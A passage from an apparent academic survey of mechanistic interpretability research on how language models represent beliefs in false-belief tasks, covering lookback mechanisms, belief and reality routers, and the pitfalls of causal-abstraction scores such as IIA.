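If the model is right, the words "beer" and "coffee" in the story carry addresses and state labels. To test this, Prakash and colleagues used a counterfactual story with the same words but the two sentences in reverse order, so that Carla fills her cup before Bob fills his bottle. They replaced the vector at "beer" with the vector at "beer" from the counterfactual story, and did the same for "coffee".

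The swap changes only the words' labels. "Beer" now has the address (2, 2) and the state label 2. The question is still about Carla and the cup, so the pointer is still (2, 2), and the causal model predicts "beer". The network's output best matched this prediction when the swap was at layers 33 to 38. The swap did not work in early layers, as expected if the vectors there carry little more than the word itself.

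The model also seems to predict that the swap should still work well past layer 38, because the swap moves the state label to "beer" and the answer lookback doesn't use that label to find the word until layers 52 to 56. The swap works over a narrower range of layers than predicted, which suggests that the equations leave out something about the later layers, such as another copy of the label elsewhere.

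### Labels at the names and objects

The labels in the addresses presumably come from the names and objects in the story. If we give Carla and the cup label 1, the new labels reach both the pointer and the address at "coffee", so the two still match. Prakash and colleagues therefore froze one copy, as described earlier, by holding the vectors at the drinks fixed. When they made the swap at layers 20 to 34, the pointer, now (1, 1), matched the old address at "beer", and the network answered "beer".

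The researchers also tested the two parts of the pointer separately, starting from questions whose answer is "unknown". For example, if the question is what Bob believes the cup contains, the pointer is (1, 2). Changing the character's label to 2 makes it (2, 2), which matches "coffee" and leads to that answer. Changing the object's label to 1 instead makes it (1, 1), which leads to "beer" in the same way.

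The researchers replace vectors in these swaps, not attention itself, so they partly infer that a pointer finds an address by matching it. As a further check, they looked for attention heads whose query weights line up with the 20 dimensions that carry the state label, and found them in later layers, where the answer lookback should take place.

### Who can see whom

Suppose the story says that Bob cannot observe Carla's actions. The answer to "What does Bob believe the cup contains?" is then "unknown". In the counterfactual story, Bob can observe her. If a swap carries over this fact, the answer should change to "coffee".

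| Where the swap takes place | Layers at which the answer changes |
|---|---|
| Visibility sentence only | 10 to 23 |
| Question and answer tokens only | after 31 |
| Both | from 10 onwards |

Between layers 24 and 31, neither swap works alone. Prakash and colleagues explain this with a third lookback. They think the network creates a label for who can see whom, keeps one copy at the visibility sentence as an address, and sends another to the question as a pointer. Changing only one copy breaks the match between them, and changing the other as well restores it.

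The gap is evidence for this, but the double swap adds less than it seems to. The visibility sentences come after the story, so if nothing else differs between the two prompts, swapping them along with the question and answer tokens replaces everything after the first difference. The network should then answer "coffee" however it uses the information. The gap could also arise if several heads carry the information forward, some before layer 24 and others as late as layer 31, because each set of tokens would then hold only part of it in the layers between. Telling the two explanations apart would require finding the subspaces of the proposed pointer and address and swapping only those.

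It is also unclear what this lookback retrieves. Prakash and colleagues stopped the second visibility sentence from attending to the first one, to the sentence about Carla's action, or to both, and then restored attention one layer at a time. Each block made the network less accurate, and much of the loss remained even after layer 15, when the character labels are already in place. They suspect that the payload is the observed character's label. If so, a question about Bob could retrieve Carla's label, changing the pointer from (1, 2) to (2, 2), which leads to "coffee". The network would then use Carla's label to look up Bob's belief. They present this as speculation and have not tested the payload with a separate swap.

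### BigToM and other networks

BigToM is closer to the ordinary false-belief task. In its stories, something changes the state of an object, and the main character either notices or does not. In one story, the two possible answers are oat milk and almond milk. Prakash and colleagues could not repeat all their experiments on BigToM because its stories are hard to vary, but those they could run gave similar results.

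| Information | Layers in CausalToM | Layers in BigToM |
|---|---|---|
| State label at the final token | 34 to 52 | 33 to 51 |
| Finished answer at the final token | after 56 | after 59 |
| Visibility, at its own sentence | 10 to 23 | up to 17 |
| Visibility, at the question | after 31 | after 26 |

In one test, the original answer was "almond milk", the second state in its story. The counterfactual came from an unrelated story whose answer, "thrilling plot", was the first state. After the patch, the network answered "oat milk", the first state in the original story. The two stories have almost nothing in common except the order of the states, so the patch most likely carried the answer's position in that order.

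However, the state labels in BigToM lie in quite different directions from those in CausalToM. The network may use the same algorithm for both, but the state label can't be aligned with a single subspace across the two datasets. A researcher who learned the subspace on restaurant stories and tested it on stories about a marble could get a low IIA even if the high-level model were right.

The other two networks also gave the predicted results on CausalToM, although Prakash and colleagues swapped only whole vectors in these networks because finding subspaces would have taken too much computing power. With two events, a label for "first" and a label for "not the second" would have the same effects, so they also tried stories with three characters, three objects and three states. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct used the same two lookbacks to solve these. But when they added visibility sentences, none of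 the three networks could solve the stories consistently, so the researchers had no reliable performance to explain.

### Larger casts and changing states

Ordering labels alone do not work for long lists. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine networks on texts such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" In the counterfactual text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They replaced the final token's vector in the original run with the one from the counterfactual run. If this vector carries Ann's place in the order, the network should answer "jam", because Ann comes second in the counterfactual text and jam is second in the original. If it carries her name, the answer should be "ale", which is what Ann loves in the original text. If it carries a direct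 pointer to the word "pie", the answer should be "pie".

When Gemma-2 2B was given a list of 20 people, order explained nearly all its answers for people at the beginning or end of the list, but only about 20% for people in the middle. For those in the middle, the network relied more on names and direct pointers, or picked someone close to the right place. Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined order, names and direct pointers in one causal model, whose predicted probabilities were very close to the network's, at 0.95 on a scale where 1 is identical. A model with only exact ordering labels scored 0.44, slightly worse than giving every answer the same probability.

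The high-level model of Prakash and colleagues is therefore probably a special case that applies to stories with few characters. In a novel with 20 characters, a network might find a belief partly by the character's name. This would affect the expected IIA more than theories of mindreading, because the name could still be one part of an address.

Changing states are a bigger problem. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, gave networks descriptions of seven boxes followed by instructions such as "Remove the jar from Box 2". They trained probes on the last token in CodeLlama-13B. For objects mentioned in the text, probes could tell nearly 90% of the time whether an object was in the box that the question was about (guessing would give about 50%). Probes trained to identify which box each object was in were right less than 30% of the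 time (guessing would give about 12%). The updated contents were not readable at the instructions either. The network seems to gather the relevant information when the question arrives, instead of updating a representation of the boxes as it processes the text.

Tang and colleagues also found that the network handles "remove" by attaching a tag to the object that makes it a less likely answer for every box, not just the one it came from, which causes errors. A similar tag on the basket, after Ben takes the marble out of it, would seriously impair the network's answers about where Anna thinks the marble is. Nobody has shown that networks tag locations this way, but CausalToM could not reveal it because nothing in its stories is removed or replaced.

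Running the lookback equations on the marble story shows the same gap. Anna puts the marble in the basket, so "basket" gets the address (Anna, marble). Ben then moves it to the box, so "box" gets the address (Ben, marble). When asked about Anna, the model finds "basket", which is right if she was away when Ben moved the marble. If she watched him, both places are relevant, and the model needs a rule that the later event replaces the earlier one, which the equations lack. Networks that pass the task must do this somehow. The BigToM results show roughly at which layers seeing matters, but not how the network chooses between two events.

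### What this means for the theories

The high-level model has no variable that holds Bob's belief before the question. As the network reads the story, it records events, each labelled with a character and an object. It combines a character and an object into a pointer only when it reads the question. This fits the version of theory-theory in which mindreaders compute beliefs on demand, and fits poorly with the version in which they keep every belief up to date. The results with boxes give some independent support, though they involve no beliefs.

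The order of the text may explain part of this result. At each word, a transformer can use only that word and the text before it, and in CausalToM the visibility sentences come after the drinks. At the word "coffee", the network has no information about whether Bob is watching, so it cannot store his belief there. It could still store the belief at the visibility sentence, but then a swap at that sentence alone should keep working until the network retrieves the belief at the question, and it does not work between layers 24 and 31. A fairer test would put the visibility sentences first, so that the network could compute each character's belief as soon as the drink is mentioned.

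Among the formalised accounts, Apperly and Butterfill's registrations are the most similar in form to the network's links, which also connect a character to an object and one simple property, the object's state. A behaviour rule fits equally well, since "name what this person put in it" gives the right drink whenever the answer isn't "unknown". In CausalToM without visibility sentences, the characters believe exactly what they learn from their own actions. The link between Bob, the bottle and the beer could therefore represent Bob's belief that the bottle contains beer or merely the fact that he filled it with beer.

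Language models also use this kind of address for facts that are not about mental states. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) studied texts that say where several people were born and where they live now. They found a grid-like subspace in Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, with the order of the people along one axis and the order of the relations along the other. Moving an activation to another cell changed which person or relation the network answered about. The network finds birthplaces and homes with a two-part address, as it does Bob's belief about the bottle. This suits a domain-general account, but a theory-theorist can reply that any theory of minds needs some way of looking things up. A more specific question is whether anything in the network separates what Bob believes from what is true. CausalToM cannot answer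 it because it contains no questions about reality. Steele and colleagues built on the lookback work to look for such a difference.

The written instructions also limit what we can conclude about theory-theory. Even if the visibility lookback works exactly as Prakash and colleagues describe, it may show how a network applies a rule it has just read, which need not be how it would use its own knowledge about seeing and believing. But a written rule can differ between two runs, which allows an experiment that trained weights do not. A researcher could give the counterfactual prompt a different rule, for example that characters believe only what they hear, and then swap activations at the instructions. The network's answers about Bob should change accordingly if it uses the written rule, and stay the same if it relies on what it learned in training instead.

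The experiments leave simulation theory largely untested, because none of them compares how the network works out its own view with how it works out a character's. The visibility lookback could still be part of a simulation, which would need a list of the events Bob knows about. Adding Carla's action to that list when Bob can see her would be one way to produce it. Gordon might object that his version starts by assuming everyone shares the same facts, and makes corrections only when something calls for them. But the network was instructed to assume the opposite, so the result is little evidence of which default it would use without that instruction.

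The selection model is also untested. If Leslie is right, the network should start from the actual contents of the cup and have to suppress "coffee" before it can output "unknown" for Bob's belief. The lookback equations have no rule for this case. One could look for the suppression step by finding components that lower the probability of "coffee" in these questions and switching them off. The selection model predicts that the network would then output "coffee", whereas a network that outputs "unknown" only because no address matches should still output "unknown".

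## Worked case of testing whether belief has machinery of its own

CausalToM has no questions about reality, but several studies from 2026 include questions about both a character's belief and the facts, or compare beliefs with photographs, paintings and other things that can differ from reality. To answer a question about Anna's belief, a network has to compute what she believes, store that value, and select it over the real one when the question arrives. Belief could have machinery of its own at any of these stages.

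| What the network has to do | If belief has its own machinery | If the machinery is general |
|---|---|---|
| Work out the value | Some steps serve only minds | The same steps serve photographs or paintings |
| Hold the value | Some directions carry only beliefs | The same directions carry facts |
| Pick the value at the question | A selector serves only beliefs | The same selector serves fiction or the past |

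### Stories about a painted cup

Steele and colleagues used short texts in which every answer is a colour. In the stories with an inferred belief, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them do it. If she saw Anna, the correct completion of "Carol thinks the cup is" is "blue". When Ben painted last, Carol's belief is false, whereas beliefs in CausalToM are never false.

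The texts with a told belief state it directly, as in "Anna believes the cup is blue", so there is nothing to infer. A third kind of text gives a belief and a conflicting fact, for example that Anna believes the cup is blue but it is really red. These texts end with "Anna thinks the cup is", "In fact the cup is" or just "The cup is".

The order of the sentences varied, so a network could not succeed by repeating the last colour. Qwen2.5-3B was right about Carol 87% of the time, but its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points depending on which painter came last. Three models with about 7 billion parameters did well in either order, so Steele and colleagues patched only models of that size or larger. Models without instruction tuning needed a few worked examples before they could answer the reality questions. These examples used different verbs and sentence patterns from the test, so that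 the networks could not simply copy them.

### Told and inferred beliefs

The researchers used Distributed Alignment Search to find eight directions that control the answer about a told belief and another eight that control the answer about an inferred one. They then tested each set on the other kind of belief and divided its effect there by its effect on the kind it was found on. Random directions score 0 on this scale.

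In the base models, each set had between 0.74 and 0.97 of its usual effect. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a tuned model. Its directions for told beliefs scored only 0.47 on inferred beliefs, while its directions for inferred beliefs scored 0.89 on told ones. Steele and colleagues suggest that tuning enlarges the part of the representation specific to inferred beliefs, but a tuned version of OLMo-2-7B did not show this asymmetry.

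No character sees anything in the texts with told beliefs, so a network that stored only what each character last saw would have nothing to store. The result therefore counts against a pure "last seen" rule and against registrations as the network's only variable. However, these texts are an easier test than the story in which a friend phones Anna, because a network can answer by repeating the colour after "Anna believes", without working out that Anna trusts what a friend tells her.

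The two sets of eight directions shared only about three. Four colours can differ along at most three independent directions, so the shared part may only encode which colour it is.

Inferred beliefs depended on what the character saw far more than told beliefs did. When the researchers changed the text so that Carol saw the other painter, the answer flipped in 99% of cases in Qwen2.5-7B and 99.5% in Mistral-7B. Adding a sentence about who saw what left every told belief unchanged in Qwen and 95% of them in Mistral. We would expect this if P, whether the character saw the event, is a parent of B only when the belief comes from seeing. All our models of the marble story use P in this way, so the result does not favour any of them over the others.

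It also comes from editing the text, not the activations. Steele and colleagues think the network gets the inferred colour through the kind of lookback that Prakash and colleagues found, but they note in their summary that they have not traced this step to particular attention heads.

### Beliefs and facts in the same directions

The texts in which a belief conflicts with a fact allow a more direct test. Steele and colleagues found the directions that control the answer about Anna's belief and used them to swap the colour in questions about reality, then did the reverse. Across three base models, the directions had 0.87 to 0.95 of their usual effect, compared with 0.03 for random directions. The figure was 0.94 when the texts were about materials instead of colours. They call these directions a value slot, and conclude that the slot holds a value without marking it as a belief or a fact.

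This is evidence against a code used only for beliefs, but not against separate variables for Anna's belief and the actual colour. The text mentions the two colours in different places, and a network can store both in the same format. The theory-theory model requires B and R to be separate variables, but they can use the same directions.

The score is also easier to achieve than it looks. The paper sometimes swaps the directions just before the answer, where they might hold the finished answer, which would affect the response to any question about a colour. In other cases it swaps them at the colour word, where they might simply identify the word. The finished answer is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the swap also worked a quarter of the way through the layers of Qwen2.5-7B, too early to expect the network to have settled on an answer.

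The network's state at the colour word also carries information about the frame. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a linear probe identified with 100% accuracy whether a colour belonged to the belief or to the fact at every layer from 1 to 28. Steele and colleagues reply that the directions that control the answer do not include this information. But later layers could still use it to find the right colour. If the question makes the network retrieve "what Anna believes", something at the word "blue" has to distinguish it from "red", and a mark for the frame would do this.

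One could test this by swapping only the marks on the two colours. If the network uses these marks, its answer about Anna should change from "blue" to "red".

### How the network picks belief or reality

To find out what the question contributes, Steele and colleagues took a text in which Anna believes a red cup is blue. The text ended with "The cup is", which the networks usually complete with "red". They replaced the values along a few directions at the last token with those from a text about a belief involving a different object and colour, such as a green bowl. The predicted answer depends on what these directions encode.

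| What the directions carry | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| The colour | green |
| The frame, belief | blue |
| Neither | red |

The networks answered "blue" in every case. The text that supplied the patch does not mention blue, so the patch cannot have contained the colour and must have made the networks retrieve Anna's belief from the original text. The reverse swap, with directions from a text about reality, changed answers about belief into answers about reality just as reliably.

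Steele and colleagues call these selecting directions a router. The routers for belief and reality are nearly perpendicular, and neither has much effect on the other's frame. For each kind of subspace, the table shows its effect on the other frame as a share of its effect on its own frame.

| Network | Value slot, used on the other frame | Router, used on the other frame |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.95 | at most 0.16 |
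| Mistral-7B | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.87 | at most 0.01 |

Before testing Mistral and OLMo, the researchers had decided that a score above 0.30 for the routers would count against separate routers.

A swap can work because it pushes a network into a state it never reaches by itself. To check for this, the researchers removed each router from otherwise unaltered runs. In OLMo-2-7B, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 0% on belief questions and from 100% to 2.2% on reality questions, because the network tended to give the answer for the other frame. Removing random directions had almost no effect. The same happened in Qwen2.5-7B, although its accuracy started at only 60% on belief questions and 77% on reality questions.

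Without their belief router, the networks tended to name the real colour, much as Leslie's mindreader names the real location when the selection processor fails. But the networks also needed a router to name the real colour, and Leslie's account has no counterpart to that router. He describes how people choose the content of someone's belief, but not how they decide whether a question is about a belief.

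The router is closer to Q, the variable for what the question is about. The theory-theory and simulation models both use Q to choose between B and R, so the router fits both equally well. Testing Leslie's account would require looking for a selector in the stories about Carol, where the network must choose between the two colours to work out her belief. Steele and colleagues tested routers only with beliefs that the text states.

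Steele and colleagues report several weaknesses in the router experiments. Adding the belief directions to a question that is already about belief should change nothing, but it disrupted some of Qwen's answers. They think the texts that supplied the patch put the network in a slightly unusual state. They learned little from the same check on Mistral, which kept its answer 67% of the time with the belief directions and 63% with random ones. Qwen2.5-7B also met their accuracy requirements on only one of five samples of texts, while Qwen2.5-14B met them on all five. All the texts come from a few templates, none of which tests predictions of what Anna will do.

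Results for beliefs about beliefs differed between models. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the directions for an ordinary belief had 90% of their usual effect on a nested one, such as what Anna thinks Ben thinks. But in Qwen2.5-14B, the nested belief had its own router, and neither router affected the other's questions. So even the selection stage is more complicated than a single switch between "belief" and "reality".

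### Paintings, dreams and yesterday

A cup can also have one colour in reality and another in a painting, in a dream or yesterday. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier proposed that language handles all such contexts the same way, with a separate "mental space" for each, whereas formal semantics gives them different logics. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) tested whether networks also handle them the same way.

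They used nine kinds of context: paintings, beliefs, dreams, films, the past, yesterday, hypotheticals, possibilities and reported speech. A typical text gives a cup one colour in reality and another in a painting, and ends with "Consider the cup". They found directions at this last word that make the network give the colour from a hypothetical context, then used the same directions on other kinds of context. They scored the result as

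transfer = (success on other kinds − success of random directions) / (success on the same kind − success of random directions)

| Network | Success on the same kind | Success on other kinds | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 100% | 81–85% | 0.73 |
| Pythia-2.8b | 100% | 92% | 0.89 |
| Falcon3-3B | 100% | 79–84% | 0.71 |

Random directions succeeded between 28% and 38% of the time. The researchers had decided in advance that a transfer of 0.7 or more would count as a shared mechanism, and Falcon3-3B only just passed. If any kind of context differed from the rest, it was painting rather than belief, because painting's directions worked less well on the others.

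This favours domain-general accounts at the selection stage, but the texts also allow a simpler explanation. Each text contains only two colours, the real one and another, so directions that mean "give the colour that isn't the real one" would work for beliefs, dreams and yesterday even if they didn't distinguish between these contexts. A text with a real colour, a painted colour and a believed colour would separate the two explanations. Steele and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether the routers for two such contexts differ.

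In one case where a text did contain two competing contexts, the routers were separate. When the text said that Anna used to believe the cup was blue and now believes it is green, the router for her past belief had no effect on questions about her present one, and vice versa. The value slot was again shared, with a transfer of at least 0.90. A network may therefore create a new selector whenever a text contains two contexts to distinguish, whatever they are.

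The small size of the networks in the table, about 3 billion parameters each, is a further concern. The researchers' own work on belief suggests that Qwen2.5-3B can't reliably distinguish a belief from a conflicting fact when answering questions, and the transfer may differ in networks that can.

For the first stage, working out the value, the most relevant result comes from a larger network, Qwen2.5-14B. The researchers compared beliefs and painting colours that a reader has to infer. The directions for inferred beliefs had almost their full effect on inferred painting colours (0.996). The directions for stated values worked about equally well on stated values (0.77) and inferred ones (0.75). So inferring a value seems to leave the same trace in the network whether the value belongs to a mind or to a picture. A domain-general account predicts this, but the result comes from one network,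 and the swap replaces only the result of the inference.

### When an answer and a conclusion come apart

In the theory-theory model, patching B should change the answers about what Anna believes, where she goes and whether she is surprised. An experiment in the companion paper bears on whether we can expect a patch to do this.

The text gave an object's colour and the rule that Anna gets blue and green things and Ben gets red and brown ones. In Qwen2.5-3B, the researchers found one set of directions that controls the reported colour and another that controls the recipient.

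| Directions swapped | Reported colour changes | Recipient changes |
|---|---|---|
| Those found for the colour | 100% | 0% |
| Those found for the recipient | 32% | 100% |

If a swap turned the cup from blue to red, the network could output "red" and still have Anna as the recipient. The separation was weaker in Falcon3-3B, where swapping the colour directions also changed the recipient 49% of the time.

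This example involves a fact about colour rather than a belief, and a rule that the text has just stated, but the same could happen with beliefs. A researcher might find directions that change the answer about Anna from "basket" to "box" without changing the network's prediction of where she will go. This would count against the theory-theory model with one B for several outputs, provided the researcher had also searched for directions that change both outputs. Steele and colleagues did not test either output for beliefs in this way.

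### Photographs and beliefs

A belief and a photograph can both go out of date, but only a belief requires a mind. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Sahin, 2026), an undergraduate thesis at Dartmouth College, uses this difference to look for attention heads that serve only mindreading. It compares sets of matched prompts for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that vary what a character believes, what is actually the case and which answer is correct. These comparisons can distinguish a head that responds to a mismatch between belief and reality from one that simply responds to the correct answer.

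Sahin found a group of attention heads in the middle layers that track whether an initial representation differs from the current state of the world. Intervening on these heads affected the answer both when the representation was someone's belief and when it was a photograph, even though the photograph stories involve no one's perspective. Another group, in later layers, retrieves the word for the answer.

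This matches the domain-general prediction that the two tasks share a mechanism. It also exposes a gap in our domain-general equation, which has a variable for what the belief or photograph shows but none for whether that differs from reality. Heads that detect a mismatch resemble the trigger in Leslie's account, which causes the processor to inhibit the real location. But Leslie's processor is part of a mechanism for beliefs, and these heads also respond to photographs.

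The two tasks could share these heads and still differ elsewhere. For the belief task, the network must compute that Anna did not see the move, whereas for the photograph task it needs only the time the photograph was taken. Heads that compute what people can see might be specific to reasoning about minds, and comparing the tasks at the mismatch stage would not find them.

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, instead looked for parts of a network that respond differently to mental states. They borrowed the method from brain imaging. One set of stories contrasts false beliefs and desires with controls such as an out-of-date printed bus timetable. Other sets involve economic games, moral judgements and what speakers intend. For each set, the researchers found the units, at most 1% of the network, whose activation differed most between the mental stories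 and the controls. They then set these units to zero and measured the effect on other tasks.

They mainly asked whether mindreading shares machinery with pragmatics, the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as with irony. Across 48 models, accuracy on the two kinds of task was moderately correlated (0.68). In 20 of these models, removing the units lowered accuracy on both. The table gives the estimated effects on the scale of their statistical model, with 95% intervals in brackets.

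| Task | Fall after removing the units | Difference from removing the least responsive units |
|---|---|---|
| Mindreading | 0.25 (0.14 to 0.35) | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) |
| Pragmatics | 0.30 (0.20 to 0.39) | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) |

The second column matters more, because most of the fall also occurred when the researchers removed the same number of units that barely distinguished mental stories from controls. Removing the chosen units did not clearly reduce accuracy on tests of grammar and simple inference, but its effect on pragmatics was not clearly larger than on those tests. Only some of the story sets gave the predicted pattern on their own. The set about speakers' intentions did not, though one would expect it to have the most in common with pragmatics.

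Some units respond differently to beliefs and photographs, but this is compatible with Sahin's finding, because a network can use some heads for both while other units respond to, say, the word "thinks". When Tsvilodub and colleagues removed the units found with the stories about beliefs and economic games, accuracy fell about as much on entity tracking, where the network has to keep track of which object is in which box, as on mindreading and pragmatics. So units selected for their response to minds also seem to help with tracking objects, again as a domain-general account would predict. Because the method sets whole units to zero, it can't show whether the tasks need the same information from them.

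### A shared store is not a shared inference

Simulation theorists claim that the same reasoning, f in the marble model, produces both the actual colour and Anna's belief. A value slot that holds both results doesn't establish this, though it may look like evidence because the network seems to represent Anna's belief as it would its own. A pocket calculator shows sums and products on the same display, but that doesn't mean it multiplies by adding. Likewise, a network could work out the actual colour with f and Anna's belief with a separate rule, f′, and write both results to the same directions.

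Told beliefs make this especially clear. If the text says that Anna believes the cup is blue, the network can fill the slot by taking the colour from the sentence, without reasoning about Anna. The other results leave the question open too. The router selects between values that are already there, and the comparison of inferred beliefs with inferred painting colours involves no inference about what is actually true.

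New versions of Steele and colleagues' stories could cover this by requiring the network to infer the real colour from a series of events in one story, and Carol's belief from the events she saw in another. Researchers could then run the two tests described earlier, swapping an inference step between the stories and altering the step itself.

### Comparing a network's own judgement with one it attributes

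The closest existing experiment comes from an AI system that designs and runs its own studies of language models. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system tested what happens when a stated belief contradicts something the network learned in training. For example, the prompt says that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, then asks either where it really is (New Jersey) or where James thinks it is. The system looked for attention heads that matter for only one of the questions and removed them. These are the results for Pythia-1B.

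| Heads removed | Correct about reality | Correct about James's belief |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 86% |
| One head, found for the belief question | 71% | 34% |
| Three heads, found for the reality question | 21% | 100% |

Removing random heads changed little. The system found a similar division in OLMo and small Qwen2.5 models, but in larger models the judgement about reality depended on many more heads.

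The search could not have found a step shared by the network's own judgement and the one it attributes to James, so their apparent use of different heads is not evidence against simulation. The search excluded heads that were strongly associated with knowledge of the world, and it counted heads as specific to one question only if removing them lowered accuracy on the other by no more than 10 percentage points. Heads that carried out a shared f would have failed both requirements. The belief question also required no inference, since the prompt states what James believes. The heads may simply choose between two available answers, as the routers do. That would explain why removing the heads for reality made the network perfect at reporting James's belief.

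Another study changed the network's own position without touching its activations. In *Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), language models negotiated over five issues, each with a private table of how many points every outcome was worth. Afterwards, a model that had taken no part, but had a table of its own, read the transcript and named one negotiator's top priority. It was right 66.6% of the time when its table matched the negotiator's and 51.6% of the time when its table was inverted. The transcript was the same in both cases, so the difference of 15 percentage points must come from the reader's own table.

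As in the marble story, egocentric errors like these could come from the reader's preferences leaking into a simulation, or from the reader copying its own top priority. Patching could help tell these apart by running the reader with each table and swapping only the representation of its own top priority, leaving the rest of the table unchanged. If the reader copies its own conclusion, the priority it attributes to the negotiator should follow the swap. If individual preferences leak in before the reasoning starts, the swap should make little difference, because the original table would still supply them.

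## How a good match can mislead and what guards against it

Some scores in the two worked cases are close to perfect, but a network can reach an IIA of 1.0 without working the way the high-level model does. In the most extreme case, the alignment map already contains the algorithm that the researcher claims to have found in the network.

### A map that contains the algorithm

DAS only rotates activations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows more flexible maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task matches any network, under five assumptions:

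- There are no more possible inputs than whole numbers, which is true of texts.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- From every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for all the algorithm's variables, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task when nobody intervenes.

To see how the proof works, suppose a network answers correctly but has no variable for Anna's belief, B, and we want to "find" B in one of its layers. The map turns that layer's activations into new coordinates. Since there are more real numbers than stories, the map can give each story its own number in every coordinate, so any one coordinate identifies the story. We assign the first coordinate to B. To read B, we look up which story the number belongs to and run the high-level model on that story, which always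 gives the right value of B.

Now we swap the first coordinate, so it identifies the counterfactual story while the others still identify the original one. No story produces this combination, so we can choose which activations the map turns it into for the remaining layers. We work out that the high-level model predicts "drawer" and pick any activations that make the network output "drawer". If we do this for every combination, IIA is 1.0, but we did all the reasoning about Anna ourselves when we built the map.

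The proof shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn maps of this kind. They used reversible neural networks as the maps and looked for an algorithm that completes sentences like the earlier one about Mary, John and the apple. An eight-layer map gave near-perfect IIA for a 410-million-parameter Pythia model at every stage of training, even though the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000. IIA was also perfect for models with random weights. On the task of comparing two pairs of objects, flexible maps scored over 80% on random networks. Flexible maps also removed the drop in later layers that DAS had shown, so the scores no longer indicated where the network keeps the variable.

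IIA was low when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences, which is a good reason to use new names and containers in the final test. Sutter and colleagues also failed to learn a good map for one of their three algorithms for comparing pairs, and they think their maps were too small.

Rotations are far less flexible. In the 410-million-parameter model, the score with linear maps rose during training roughly as the model's accuracy did. But restricting the maps to rotations assumes that networks store variables along straight directions, and they may not. According to Geiger and colleagues, small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence store each symbol's identity as a direction and its position as a magnitude. If a language model stored Anna's belief in a similar way, DAS could miss it.

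One defence of linear maps is that later layers can easily read information stored along a direction. Geiger and colleagues add that nobody has found a causal variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model. However, most searches have used linear maps, which would rarely have found one. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case, and admit that they lean towards the linear view but cannot formally justify it. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so they too may have learned part of the task. This is another reason to repeat the search on a network with random weights.

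### Several algorithms in one small network

Limiting the map does not guarantee a unique match. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained very small networks on exclusive or (XOR), which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. A false-belief question with two containers has this form. Suppose the marble always moves to the other container. Let x be 1 if the marble starts in the box, and y be 1 if Anna sees the move. She thinks the marble is in the box if exactly one of x and y is 1.

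There are many ways to compute XOR. One algorithm checks that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another checks whether only the first input is true and whether only the second is. These algorithms have different intermediate variables. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms on a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trying every group of neurons. Both algorithms reached an IIA of 1.0, and together they matched the network in 159 different ways.

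They also worked in the other direction, first looking for parts of the network that solve the task on their own and then interpreting the neurons in those parts as logic gates. They found 85 such parts, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each.

| Neurons per hidden layer | Median matches, starting from algorithms | Median interpretations, starting from parts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 38 |
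| 5 | 3,700 | 910,000 |

Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match. Choosing the simplest explanation did not leave a single winner either.

These networks are tiny, and XOR has only four inputs (apart from added noise), so a wrong match has few chances to fail. Stories with many containers and characters give it more chances to fail. The number of matches also fell when the researchers trained a network on more logic gates at once, up to four, which is another reason to test a belief variable on several outputs. Still, Méloux and colleagues are right that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large networks has to show that it does.

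Interventional Separation Selection can eliminate wrong candidates only from those someone has listed. The score is also limited. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, point out that IIA uses only the high-level model's output, not its variables or mechanisms. They dropped the high-level model and specified only the possible answers and which one each swap should produce. On a standard benchmark, the subspaces they found did about as well as those found with a full algorithm.

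In Anna's story, swapping B therefore mainly tests what happens after B, but the theories disagree about how the mindreader arrives at B.

In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) define a stricter kind of match, in which each mechanism of the high-level model corresponds to a specific part of the network. They leave open how often typical examples meet this standard.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, compare networks with each other. They make variants of each network that should keep its algorithm. If two networks share an algorithm, a variant of the first should be about as similar to the second as to the first. They tested this on transformers built to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, using four algorithms that sort the list and two that count. On a scale where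 1 means indistinguishable, pairs of different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs of one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01.

One could use this method to compare a language model with networks built to follow each theory of mindreading. The models would need to be similar enough in other ways for the comparison to be fair, which may be hard to arrange.

### One circuit, two descriptions

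Which algorithm a network matches also depends on what counts as an intervention. Geiger and colleagues show this with the two earlier models for comparing pairs, written here as circuits that take two shapes and two faces as input.

- The first circuit computes B₁ (do the shapes match?) and B₂ (do the faces match?), then outputs 1 if B₁ = B₂.
- The second computes D₁ (do the shapes match?) and, directly from all four items, D₂ (the final answer). It then outputs D₂.

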